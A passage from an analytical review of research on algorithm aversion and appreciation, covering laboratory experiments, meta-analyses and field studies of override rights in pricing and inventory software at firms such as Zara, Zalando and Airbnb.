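Cheng and Chouldechova are also the most cautious about the original finding. They tried to repeat it on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and report only partial confirmation and problems with reproducibility. An earlier workshop paper on the same project, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, also reports that involving users does not always make them rely on the algorithm more. The bicycle and share price experiments support the original finding, so the effect is probably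 real, but a firm should not count on an increase of 20 or 40 points with its own customers.

### Whether people correct the right mistakes

People must use their control well to be in charge in more than name. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether they do, with the same task of predicting maths scores. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, and learned that the two were equally accurate on average. They could not choose to rely on their own judgment instead. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it as much as they liked.

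Participants picked the model in 66% of their choices when they could not adjust the forecasts, and the share rose by 7 points when they could. This increase was much smaller than in the other experiments because of the design. In the other experiments, people who rejected the algorithm kept full control by forecasting for themselves. Here they had to rely on somebody or something else either way, and the right to adjust applied to both sources.

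Even a small increase is slightly at odds with Study S5. If adjustability makes people and algorithms equally more attractive, it should not change how participants choose between them. Perhaps a small part of the wish for control is specific to machines. But the two experiments had different participants and offered different alternatives, and an increase of 7 points is weak evidence.

Participants who could change the algorithm's recommendation did so in 63% of cases, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who had to submit the recommendation unchanged. Yet they rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

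Sele and Chugunova then looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, where a human check should be most useful. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better recommendations. When they did step in, they moved the bad ones by 9.6 percentiles and the better ones by 11.3. They also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone. People intervened least where intervention was most needed, whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person.

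The participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned the true scores, so they had little chance of telling which recommendations were badly wrong. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a buyer who knows that a rival shop has just closed, has a better chance. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and extra information could change the result. They also warn that real systems may use more data than a person can take in, which would leave the human checker with less information than the algorithm.

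The experiment shows how easily an override can serve a seller's purpose without serving the purpose of laws on human oversight. The override drew people towards the algorithm and made them feel surer of the outcome, but it did nothing to catch large errors. Participants did not seem troubled by this. Asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% answered 100.

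### From a bonus to a purchase

None of these experiments charged participants for control. In most of them, each participant saw only one version of the algorithm, fixed or adjustable, and decided whether to use it. The results are therefore evidence about whether people are more likely to use an algorithm they can adjust, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would pay extra for that control.

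The second round of Study 3 comes closest to a test of the premium route, because participants could choose between a fixed and an adjustable model. Most chose the adjustable one, and they gave up very little money for it. In the first round, where participants were randomly assigned a method, free adjustment had cost them 1 cent in 19, or about 5% of the bonus, which is less than the control premium that Owens and colleagues estimated. But participants may well have expected their adjustments to earn them money, and nobody asked them whether they would still want the adjustable model if it cost 5 cents more.

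Keeping control took participants no extra time either. In Studies 1 and 2, everyone had to enter forecasts for 20 students, whichever option they picked. A customer who buys a fixed algorithm saves that time, and for many products this is the main reason to buy. An experiment that pays people to spend twenty minutes on the task cannot measure how many of them would rather spend that time on something else.

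The alternative to the algorithm was also unusual, because participants who turned it down made their own forecasts, at no charge and without being accountable to anyone. A customer who dislikes a fixed product will often compare it with another firm's, which may be cheaper or more accurate. Sele and Chugunova's experiment is closer to that situation, because people had to rely on one outside source or another. In that experiment, the right to adjust changed only 7 choices in 100.

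The participants were students and online workers whose forecasts made no difference to them beyond a few dollars. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. A professional has a reputation to protect and may care more about making the final decision, or may be glad to have a model to blame. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers wanted to find out whether professionals with real money at stake would behave the same way, and that a few organisations were interested in running experiments on their own employees or customers.

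Each experiment took place in a single session, a limitation that Bohlen and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. Study 3 asked people to choose again after using the algorithm, but only for a second set of ten forecasts in the same sitting. By then, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model were willing to use it without adjustments. A twenty-minute experiment cannot show whether the other 70% would have become willing over time, as the schools that Massey worked with did.

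## When people prefer the algorithm, and whether aversion lasts

People often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's at first, a reaction Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. If most customers react this way, sellers have less aversion to overcome than the 2015 and 2018 experiments suggest, and less reason to offer customers control to reduce it.

### How far people move towards advice

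In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues measured *weight on advice*. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The measure is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then revised their guesses after receiving advice. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Their weight on advice is the fraction of the distance they moved from their first guess toward the advice. It averaged 0.45 among participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if told the advice came from an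 algorithm, but only to 149 if told it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

The preference also appeared in tasks that seem to suit a machine less. When participants predicted how songs would rank in the US charts, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's 0.21. When they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected the opposite. In another experiment, 39 of 52 students chose the algorithm as their adviser over a fellow participant.

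People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. The best way to use one other person's guess is usually to average it with your own, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weight for the algorithm's advice at 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the ideal weight for it.

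All these participants also made the final decision themselves. After seeing the advice they could enter any number, much as people could with the freely adjustable model in the 2018 experiments. Their appreciation of the algorithm therefore doesn't show that they would hand over the decision to it. In most of the experiments, they moved their answers less than halfway towards the algorithm's.

### Experts, strangers and oneself

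Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security and made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. The online workers again relied more on the algorithm's advice than on other people's, but the professionals heavily discounted both. As a result, online workers who received algorithmic advice made better forecasts than professionals who received it.

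The two groups differed in more than expertise; for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Still, the result partly answers the question Dietvorst and colleagues left open about professional forecasters. A firm that sells forecasting software to experts may meet resistance that has little to do with algorithms.

People also favour an algorithm less when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested this with the state-ranking task from the 2015 experiments. They asked 403 people whose forecast should set their bonus, before anyone had made or seen a forecast. The table compares their results with those of two groups in the larger state study by Dietvorst and colleagues.

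| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen it err? | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant's forecast | No | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | Their own forecast | No | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Their own forecast | No | 54% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Their own forecast | Yes, and their own errors too | 42% |

The algorithm's share fell by 22 points when people could choose their own forecast instead of a stranger's. Participants had about the same confidence in the algorithm either way, but more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, so the drop reflects their opinion of themselves more than of algorithms. Seeing both forecasters make errors reduced the share by 12 points. The two middle rows also differ by 12 points, although people in them faced practically the same choice, so differences between samples can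 matter as much as seeing errors.

These results are largely compatible. People tend to choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgment when they have not seen the algorithm fail, but many prefer their own judgment once they have. A customer who buys forecasting software on its reputation may well move from the first situation to the second, since they will see its mistakes only later and will by then be comparing it with their own judgment. For such software, aversion would threaten renewals more than first sales.

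Aversion also depends on whether the human adviser is an expert. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file for the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, average aversion to AI was 0.27 standard deviations when the alternative was an expert and practically zero when it was an ordinary person. About four-fifths of the results involved experts. In the studies by Logg and colleagues, the human advisers were mostly other participants, which helps explain why the algorithm did so well.

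Another explanation for the conflicting findings, from Logg and Schlund (2024), is that people express aversion when they imagine a choice and appreciation when they make a real judgment. The pooled evidence supports this only weakly. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, aversion averaged 0.16 where choices had real consequences and 0.22 where they did not. It averaged 0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and 0.23 in the others. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and aversion was slightly larger in field studies than elsewhere. Only 52 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results came from choices with real consequences. Their conclusion that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic therefore deserves some caution.

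### Tasks that seem to need a person

Aversion also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to call for opinion or intuition. One experiment measured real choices, though free ones, by counting clicks on advertisements for advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal.

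Castelo and colleagues think that people see machines as logical but incapable of emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that need either. To test this, they measured how much people relied on an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. The average reliance score was 0.41 when they described share prices as driven by numerical indicators, but 0.22 when they described them as driven by feelings and intuition. Most of this difference disappeared among participants who had first read that algorithms can create art and music and recognise emotions. Their reliance was between 0.36 and 0.40 under both descriptions.

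The apparent conflict with the dating result of Logg and colleagues may arise because their participants were predicting somebody else's reaction on a numerical scale, with a group of strangers as the human alternative, rather than choosing an adviser for their own love life. The pooled evidence suggests that the division between objective and subjective tasks is weaker than the click rates imply. In *Descriptive Statistics*, aversion was 0.19 for objective tasks and 0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

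Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose a different division. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Their meta-analysis covers 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 of a standard deviation where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, the reverse of what Logg and Schlund's explanation would predict.

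The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for each combination of the two conditions, after the removal of eight extreme results:

| How people see the task | Average preference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI more capable, no need for personal treatment | 0.27 towards AI |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | 0.43 towards humans |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | 0.36 towards humans |
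| AI less capable, no need for personal treatment | 0.47 towards humans |

Where people wanted personal treatment, believing the AI was more capable did not reduce their preference for humans. This is probably the best evidence that some demand for humans could survive better AI, although it rests on only 14 samples with 3,400 people. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel the decision requires understanding their own circumstances.

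But, as Sunstein and Gaffe's point about deference implies, these patients are not asking to make the decision themselves. Their demand could keep doctors in work without giving any patient more control. It may also rest on a belief that machines cannot take account of what is particular about a person, and that belief could change. An AI system that knows a patient's full history might satisfy some of these people. In the studies pooled by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was 0.13 where the AI recognised people's individuality and 0.24 where it did not, but that difference, too, could be due to chance.

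### Doubts about ability, or dislike

A person can avoid an algorithm because they think it worse, or because they dislike using it even when they think it just as good. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, builds an economic model of the two motives, which she calls belief-based and preference-based. The model extends an earlier one of gender discrimination. In it, an evaluator judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. In slightly simplified notation:

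aversion = w × (H − A) + (d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>H</sub>)

Here H and A are the average abilities the evaluator expects of humans and algorithms, and d<sub>H</sub> and d<sub>A</sub> are the evaluator's dislike of work from each. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the influence of prior expectations. It equals p ÷ (p + s), where p is the precision of those expectations and s is the precision of what the evaluator can see of the work. When the quality of the work is easy to see, s is large and w is close to zero.

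Suppose someone expects humans to outperform algorithms by 10 points and has an extra dislike of algorithms worth 2 points. If their expectations and the visible evidence are equally precise, w is 0.5 and their aversion is 5 + 2 = 7 points. If the evidence becomes nine times as precise as their expectations, w falls to 0.1 and their aversion falls to 1 + 2 = 3 points. If they come to believe that algorithms are as able as humans, only the 2 points of dislike remain, however precise the evidence is.

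Better AI raises A, at least once people notice the improvement, so it reduces aversion that comes from doubts about ability. It doesn't change d<sub>A</sub>, so only dislike could outlast the improvement. Even then, dislike might not determine many purchases. If the person in the example came to expect algorithms to do better by 10 points, with w at 0.5, that belief would add 5 points in the algorithm's favour and outweigh the dislike.

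Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. They read five answers to economic questions and judged whether each was correct, earning £0.50 for each correct judgment. Some believed that economists had written the answers, others believed that AI chatbots had, and a control group knew nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the supposed source. Half of the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and the other half got questions that called for judgment under uncertainty. Doubts about a source's ability should matter more for the uncertain questions, while dislike of the source should affect both kinds equally.

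She found neither. She measured the number of answers a person accepted minus the number they rejected. On the uncertain questions, the economists' answers scored 0.26 higher than the chatbots'. Changing a rejection to an acceptance raises the score by 2, so this difference is about one extra acceptance for every eight people. On the mathematical questions, the chatbots' answers scored 0.12 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

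The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Antoniou estimates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect on the uncertain questions. She also suggests that people may not trust economists much, and that aversion may be more common when people delegate a decision and could regret the outcome. Her participants judged finished answers and made up their own minds without delegating anything, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have let a chatbot decide for them.

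*Descriptive Statistics* provides a rough check on how much dislike remains when the AI and the human are equally able. Aversion was 0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, 0.23 where they performed equally well, and 0.11 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) where the AI performed better. Most of the aversion therefore depends on how well the AI performs relative to the human. The 0.23 could be dislike, but it could also come from people who did not notice or did not believe that the AI was as good.

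Two studies give good reason to suspect the latter. Kotzian and colleagues found that people overlook an algorithm's superior performance. They also found that people acted on the performance they perceived when the forecaster was human, but not when it was an algorithm. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical runs of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Participants responded most to a good record when they thought it was a human's, less when they thought it was an AI's, and least when they thought it came from dice. An AI product may therefore need a longer run of success than a person to earn the same trust.

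People judge an algorithm's ability by more than its track record. *Preventing algorithm aversion* describes five experiments with 1,167 people on financial and health tasks, in which participants used an algorithm more if it was labelled as one that learns. This agrees with Reich and colleagues' earlier finding about learning. If a label can change people's minds, dislike cannot explain all of their reluctance.

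### Whether aversion fades

Experience can weaken aversion even when people see the algorithm make many mistakes. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and those who relied on intuition usually did significantly worse. All participants learned the result after every round and earned money for being right, and over time they used the algorithm more.

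This looks like the opposite of the 2015 result. Filiz and colleagues attribute the change to people gradually realizing that they had overestimated themselves. The task probably made that easier, since each forecast was either right or wrong and people had 40 rounds to keep count. The 2015 participants had far fewer rounds and had to compare errors of different sizes. Many commercial decisions give even poorer feedback. For example, a manager who rejects a candidate recommended by a hiring model never learns how that candidate would have done.

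Average aversion has also changed over the years. The table shows it by publication date for the studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, as reported in *Descriptive Statistics*. The figures are in standard deviations, and positive ones mean that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans.

| Published | All responses | Judgments of ability | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
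| Before 2010 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

By the last period, people on average no longer judged AI to be less able. Their feelings about it had also become much less negative, but some aversion remained in both feelings and behaviour. This is roughly what we would expect if doubts about ability had disappeared but a small dislike remained. Habit may also have played a part, as the work of Tariq and colleagues suggests.

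But the figures come from different people doing different tasks, so part of the decline may reflect changes in what researchers chose to study. Only 14 of the 440 results date from before 2010. Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, which fits poorly with the idea that familiarity alone removes it.

Nearly all of this evidence predates today's models. Logg and colleagues' algorithm was an average of guesses, and Castelo and Filiz published their experiments before large language model chatbots were common. Qin and colleagues published their article in 2025, but the newest study on their list is from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis end in 2023. Even Antoniou, who ran her experiment in 2025, used answers from older chatbots such as ChatGPT-3 and Google Bard. If aversion comes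 mostly from doubts about ability, these averages probably overstate how much aversion remains.

The few experiments with language models have had similar results. In a second stage of their experiment, Herold and colleagues told participants that they had done well or badly, then let them choose an AI or a human forecaster for a final round. Being told they had done badly did not put participants off the AI any more than off the human. But the feedback was about the participants' own bets, so this was a milder test than watching an algorithm err repeatedly.

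Some researchers now worry more about excessive trust. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI designed to sometimes give wrong answers, as described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What the Studies Say About How AI Affects Your Brain*. Participants could overrule the AI, but they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People who trusted AI highly had 3.5 times greater odds of following a faulty answer. If customers behave like this, they would decide very little even if a seller gave them complete control over an AI's answers.

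People could become less averse to AI without wanting less control, because those who object to an AI acting without them may keep objecting after they stop doubting its ability. *Descriptive Statistics* also reports that average aversion was 0.28 where the AI had extensive autonomy and 0.05 where its autonomy was limited. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two is statistically significant. The two figures come from different studies, so something other than autonomy may explain part of the gap, but the gap is consistent with the 2018 experiments on adjustable models.

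## Pricing and ordering software that its users can override

Firms have long used adjustable algorithms to set prices and order stock. Users of this software make such decisions every week, and some of their employers have run experiments to measure what the overrides cost or earn. This evidence comes from conditions closer to a real market than a twenty-minute forecasting task. But most of these users work with software their employer chose, and the employer can remove an override that staff want to keep, though an independent seller can refuse a pricing tool they dislike.

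### Accepting or overriding a recommendation

A pricing tool forecasts how much of a product will sell at various prices and picks the price that should earn the most. An ordering tool forecasts demand and works out how much stock each shop or machine needs. A person then accepts or overrides the result.

How much control managers have over prices depends largely on what happens if they do nothing. At the Spanish fashion chain Zara, software recommended clearance prices each week and managers decided whether to adopt them (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, *Believing in Analytics*, 2023). At the online fashion retailer Zalando, the algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager replaces it (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024). Zalando's managers override about 7% of daily prices, on products that bring in about 15% of revenue.

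How much influence busy people have therefore depends on what the software does when they don't respond. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* reports that hotel managers find it hard to adjust room prices because they receive so many recommendations. When a manager cannot keep up, the old price stays in place if the software only advises, but the algorithm sets the price if it acts by default.

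Employers have their own reasons to allow overrides. Staff may know about a trend or local event that is missing from the data, and they can catch absurd results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automatic pricing pushed above $23 million, and a software fault that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. When employers allow overrides for these reasons, we can't infer whether staff want them.

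### What overrides do to profits

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured the cost of overrides at a car parts retailer. Its software flagged products for removal from particular stores, but merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could keep them on the shelves. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant in the rest.

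The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they raised it for products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because the software has little sales history to use for a new product, so a merchant's knowledge counts for more. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products, perhaps because merchants were reluctant to let them go.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

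The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues shows when such adjustments make a forecast more reliable. Let *e* be the algorithm's error and *a* the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the final error is:

var(*e* + *a*) = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*)

Adjusting always adds noise equal to var(*a*). It helps only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, strongly enough that the covariance falls below −½ var(*a*). In the experiment, var(*a*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the adjustments cut the variance of the error by about 1,770. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no information that the model lacked, and their changes mostly added noise.

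Of the 17,476 products, the fifth with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain from the merchants' adjustments. For some low-margin products, adjustments reduced profits. Yet among established products, which made up nearly the whole range, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the low-margin products, almost as many as the 82% they changed for high-margin ones.

The two experiments are weak evidence that firms should let people change an algorithm's inputs but not its output, because one concerned removing products and the other stocking them. If firms should do this, though, it is a problem for the adoption route. In the laboratory, giving people a say over inputs did little to make them more willing to use an algorithm, so the kind of control that earns a firm the most may be one that users care little about.

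Zalando tested overrides on a larger scale. Its category managers each oversee one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can increase the discounts the algorithm sets. They must choose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it. In the first experiment, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, Zalando predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, then blocked a random share of the overrides that compared worst. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and Zalando blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality.

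| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Effect on price | Effect on sales | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the worst predictions | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |

The figures are for products that managers had tried to reprice. The 237% is so large partly because some of these products were making a loss to begin with. Huelden and colleagues divided the overrides in the second experiment by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profits. They recommend that firms use the prediction to block only the less promising overrides. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

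In the first experiment, Zalando blocked some of the managers' prices for 15 days without their knowledge, so those overrides were in effect placebo controls. An employer can evidently run such a system for a while without staff objecting, though they might object if they found out.

### Why staff ignore the software

Employees sometimes override software for reasons other than a wish for control. At Zara, one manager per country set clearance prices, and a trial of pricing software in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then required managers in countries where it owned the shops to use the software, but let them override it. Franchisees, the separate companies that ran its shops elsewhere, could ignore the software. Zara tied managers' bonuses to revenue and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

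In the winter sales of 2010, managers in countries with company-owned shops accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. Many managers kept to their old rule of cutting prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software aimed for the highest revenue, even if that left some clothes unsold. Its median recommendation was no price cut that week, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

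Workload affected the two groups differently. With each additional price to set within a product group, own-shop managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-shop managers, who all worked at headquarters, felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues, while franchise managers had nobody to impress and could leave the extra work to the software. If that is right, some of the managers' apparent attachment to making decisions came from their work setting rather than from personal preference.

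Zara got managers to follow its software's recommendations more often while still letting them override it. It first added a revenue measure to the screen, which made no clear difference. A year later, it added the manager's own figure from the previous year beside that measure, and franchise managers' adherence rose by more than 9 points relative to that of own-shop managers. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes.

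Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested whether workers would follow an algorithm more if it used their opinions. At a company that ran drinks machines around Tokyo, his algorithm advised workers each week which drinks to put in each machine, then learned from the sales. It had raised revenue in simulations but did not in the field, because most workers did not follow it. Some workers also gave forecasts for new products, which the algorithm used as its starting point. This made workers slightly more willing to follow the advice, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

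According to an earlier HKUST summary (2022), workers gave the extra work as their main reason for not complying. This motive is very different from wanting to make the final decision. A worker who ignores advice because it means carrying more crates might be happy with an algorithm that required less carrying, even if it gave them no say.

Some results also suggest something closer to a wish for control. The best performers were more likely than others to ignore the advice, but more likely to follow it once the algorithm included their forecasts. Workers who were used to more discretion also followed the advice less, and including their forecasts had more effect on them. These differences between workers were not randomly assigned, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that skilled people resist software that disregards their judgment. Asking such people for a forecast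 may be an easy way for an employer to get them to accept the software, while the algorithm still makes the final recommendation.

### Employers who narrow the choice

Dietvorst and colleagues advised managers to offer people some control over an algorithm so that they would use it. An employer can instead require them to use it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* describes an experiment at an online education company whose sales staff could use an algorithm to match potential customers with teachers. Staff mostly used it for unpromising customers and relied on their own judgment for promising ones. The algorithm's sales record therefore looked poor, which confirmed the staff's doubts about it.

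The company made some staff use the algorithm for three weeks and barred others from using it. Being forced to use the algorithm increased staff's voluntary use of it by 15.8 percentage points in the month after the experiment, and they also gave it more of the promising customers. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* attributes the increase mainly to learning, because staff had finally seen how the algorithm performed on a fair mix of cases. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, advises firms to impose such trial periods.

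This is a serious problem for the adoption route inside firms. If three weeks of compulsion can remove much of the reluctance, an employer has little need to win acceptance with a permanent override. But the experiment followed staff for only a month, and they had the right to refuse again throughout that time. A permanent order might have caused more resentment.

More recent evidence suggests that employers can profit from letting workers override an algorithm within limits. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An algorithm set how much of each product to put in each machine. One group of workers could not override it, a second could override it freely, and a third could reduce the amounts of at most two products per machine.

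Unlimited overrides lowered stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a limit were better at choosing which products to override, and that the gains were largest among experienced workers and for products whose sales were growing. The result for growing products matches what Kesavan and Kushwaha found among car parts merchants.

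Most of the limits in the 2018 laboratory experiments let people change every forecast, but only by a little. One group could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount. The vending company also capped the number of changes, but much more tightly, at two products per machine, so its workers had to decide which cases mattered. A cap on the number of overrides seems better suited to catching large errors than a limit on their size, because it allows large corrections. A cap as tight as the vending company's also leaves nearly all of the decisions to the algorithm.

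Zalando's filter and the vending company's limit both came out of experiments, and neither shows that retailers in general have narrowed override rights. The 2025 spare parts experiment gives firms a reason to widen those rights, at least over forecasts for their most profitable products. But in all three cases, the argument for keeping people involved is that they add to profits. If better data gave the algorithm the information that merchants now supply, that argument would no longer hold, whatever the merchants wanted.

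Employees may also be slow to use control when they get it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers began to use this freedom only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. They may have needed time to learn or been afraid of making a mistake, but in either case they do not seem to have been eager to set prices themselves.

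### Sellers who choose for themselves

Airbnb cannot give its hosts orders of this kind. In 2015 the company introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that changes a property's nightly rate according to demand. Hosts choose whether to switch it on, and it then adjusts prices within limits they set, according to Rotman School of Management's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm*. One of these limits is a minimum rate (Tech Brew, 2021). Airbnb promised that hosts might earn less on a particular night but would get more bookings and more money overall.

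Most hosts in the best-known study of this tool did not use it, even though it was free and they could limit it or turn it off. From the laboratory evidence, one would expect hosts to accept such a tool readily. According to ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication, researchers followed more than 9,000 properties in seven US cities from July 2015 to August 2017, and only 2,118 of them opted in. That is fewer than a quarter, even counting hosts who used the tool only briefly. Being adjustable did not make the tool popular, although even fewer hosts might have used it if they had been unable to limit it.

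Some hosts who refused the tool probably lost money. Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021) reports that the revenue gap between white and Black hosts shrank by about 70% among those who adopted it. Black hosts had the most to gain, but far fewer of them adopted the tool, so the gap among all hosts widened.

The lost revenue is not a good measure of how much hosts value control, because some may never have noticed the tool and others may not have believed that it would earn them more. Hosts also have good reason to be wary of pricing advice from a platform that takes a fee on bookings, since a lower price can fill more nights while the host bears the extra cleaning and wear. A minimum rate protects them against the worst of this. Hosts' wish for control is therefore partly caution towards a business partner with different interests,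 and a more accurate algorithm would not remove it.

Independent sellers on online marketplaces have a wider choice, since they can buy repricing software that changes their prices automatically in response to competitors. Some of these products learn by themselves, while others follow rules the seller designs. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) studies the second kind in an experiment where participants build their own pricing algorithm on a dashboard. With this kind, the seller sets the pricing policy and the software sets each price, which suits a seller who wants a say but has no time to check each change.

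Providers can still influence what sellers do with that control. Many warn sellers against price wars, and some have added AI assistants that advise them. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* points out that such features may steer sellers towards rules that keep prices high, and that a provider paid a share of sellers' revenue would have an incentive to include them.

Only one of these experiments, run in a laboratory, directly tested whether an override attracts people who run their own business. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants act as firms in two-firm markets and set prices from 0 to 5 over many rounds. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices matched, and would pay no more than 4. One group set prices unaided. In the other two groups, participants could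 adopt an algorithm at the start of each of five games. Those who adopted it had to accept its prices for the whole game in one group, but could override them in any round in the other.

The algorithm was designed to keep both firms at a price of 4, where each earned 120 per round. A firm that undercut it by charging 3 would win all the customers and earn 180. In the next round, the algorithm would charge 1, and if the other firm did the same, each would earn 30. Undercutting was therefore usually less profitable, bringing in 210 over two rounds compared with 240 for staying at 4.

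As in the earlier experiments, more people adopted the algorithm when they could override it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the groups and games, but it fell with experience in both groups, partly because participants kept undercutting the algorithm or overriding its prices. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it. The lower prices helped the simulated customers but hurt the firms, whose reason for using the algorithm was to raise profit.

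So the option to override attracted more users but did not keep them, and their use of it undermined the software's purpose. This algorithm was unusual because it succeeded only if nobody deviated, a weakness that a tool for ordering stock does not have. Normann and colleagues also made people who had delegated their pricing click through every round, so delegating saved them no time. A real shopkeeper with thousands of prices to set would have had a stronger reason to keep using the software.

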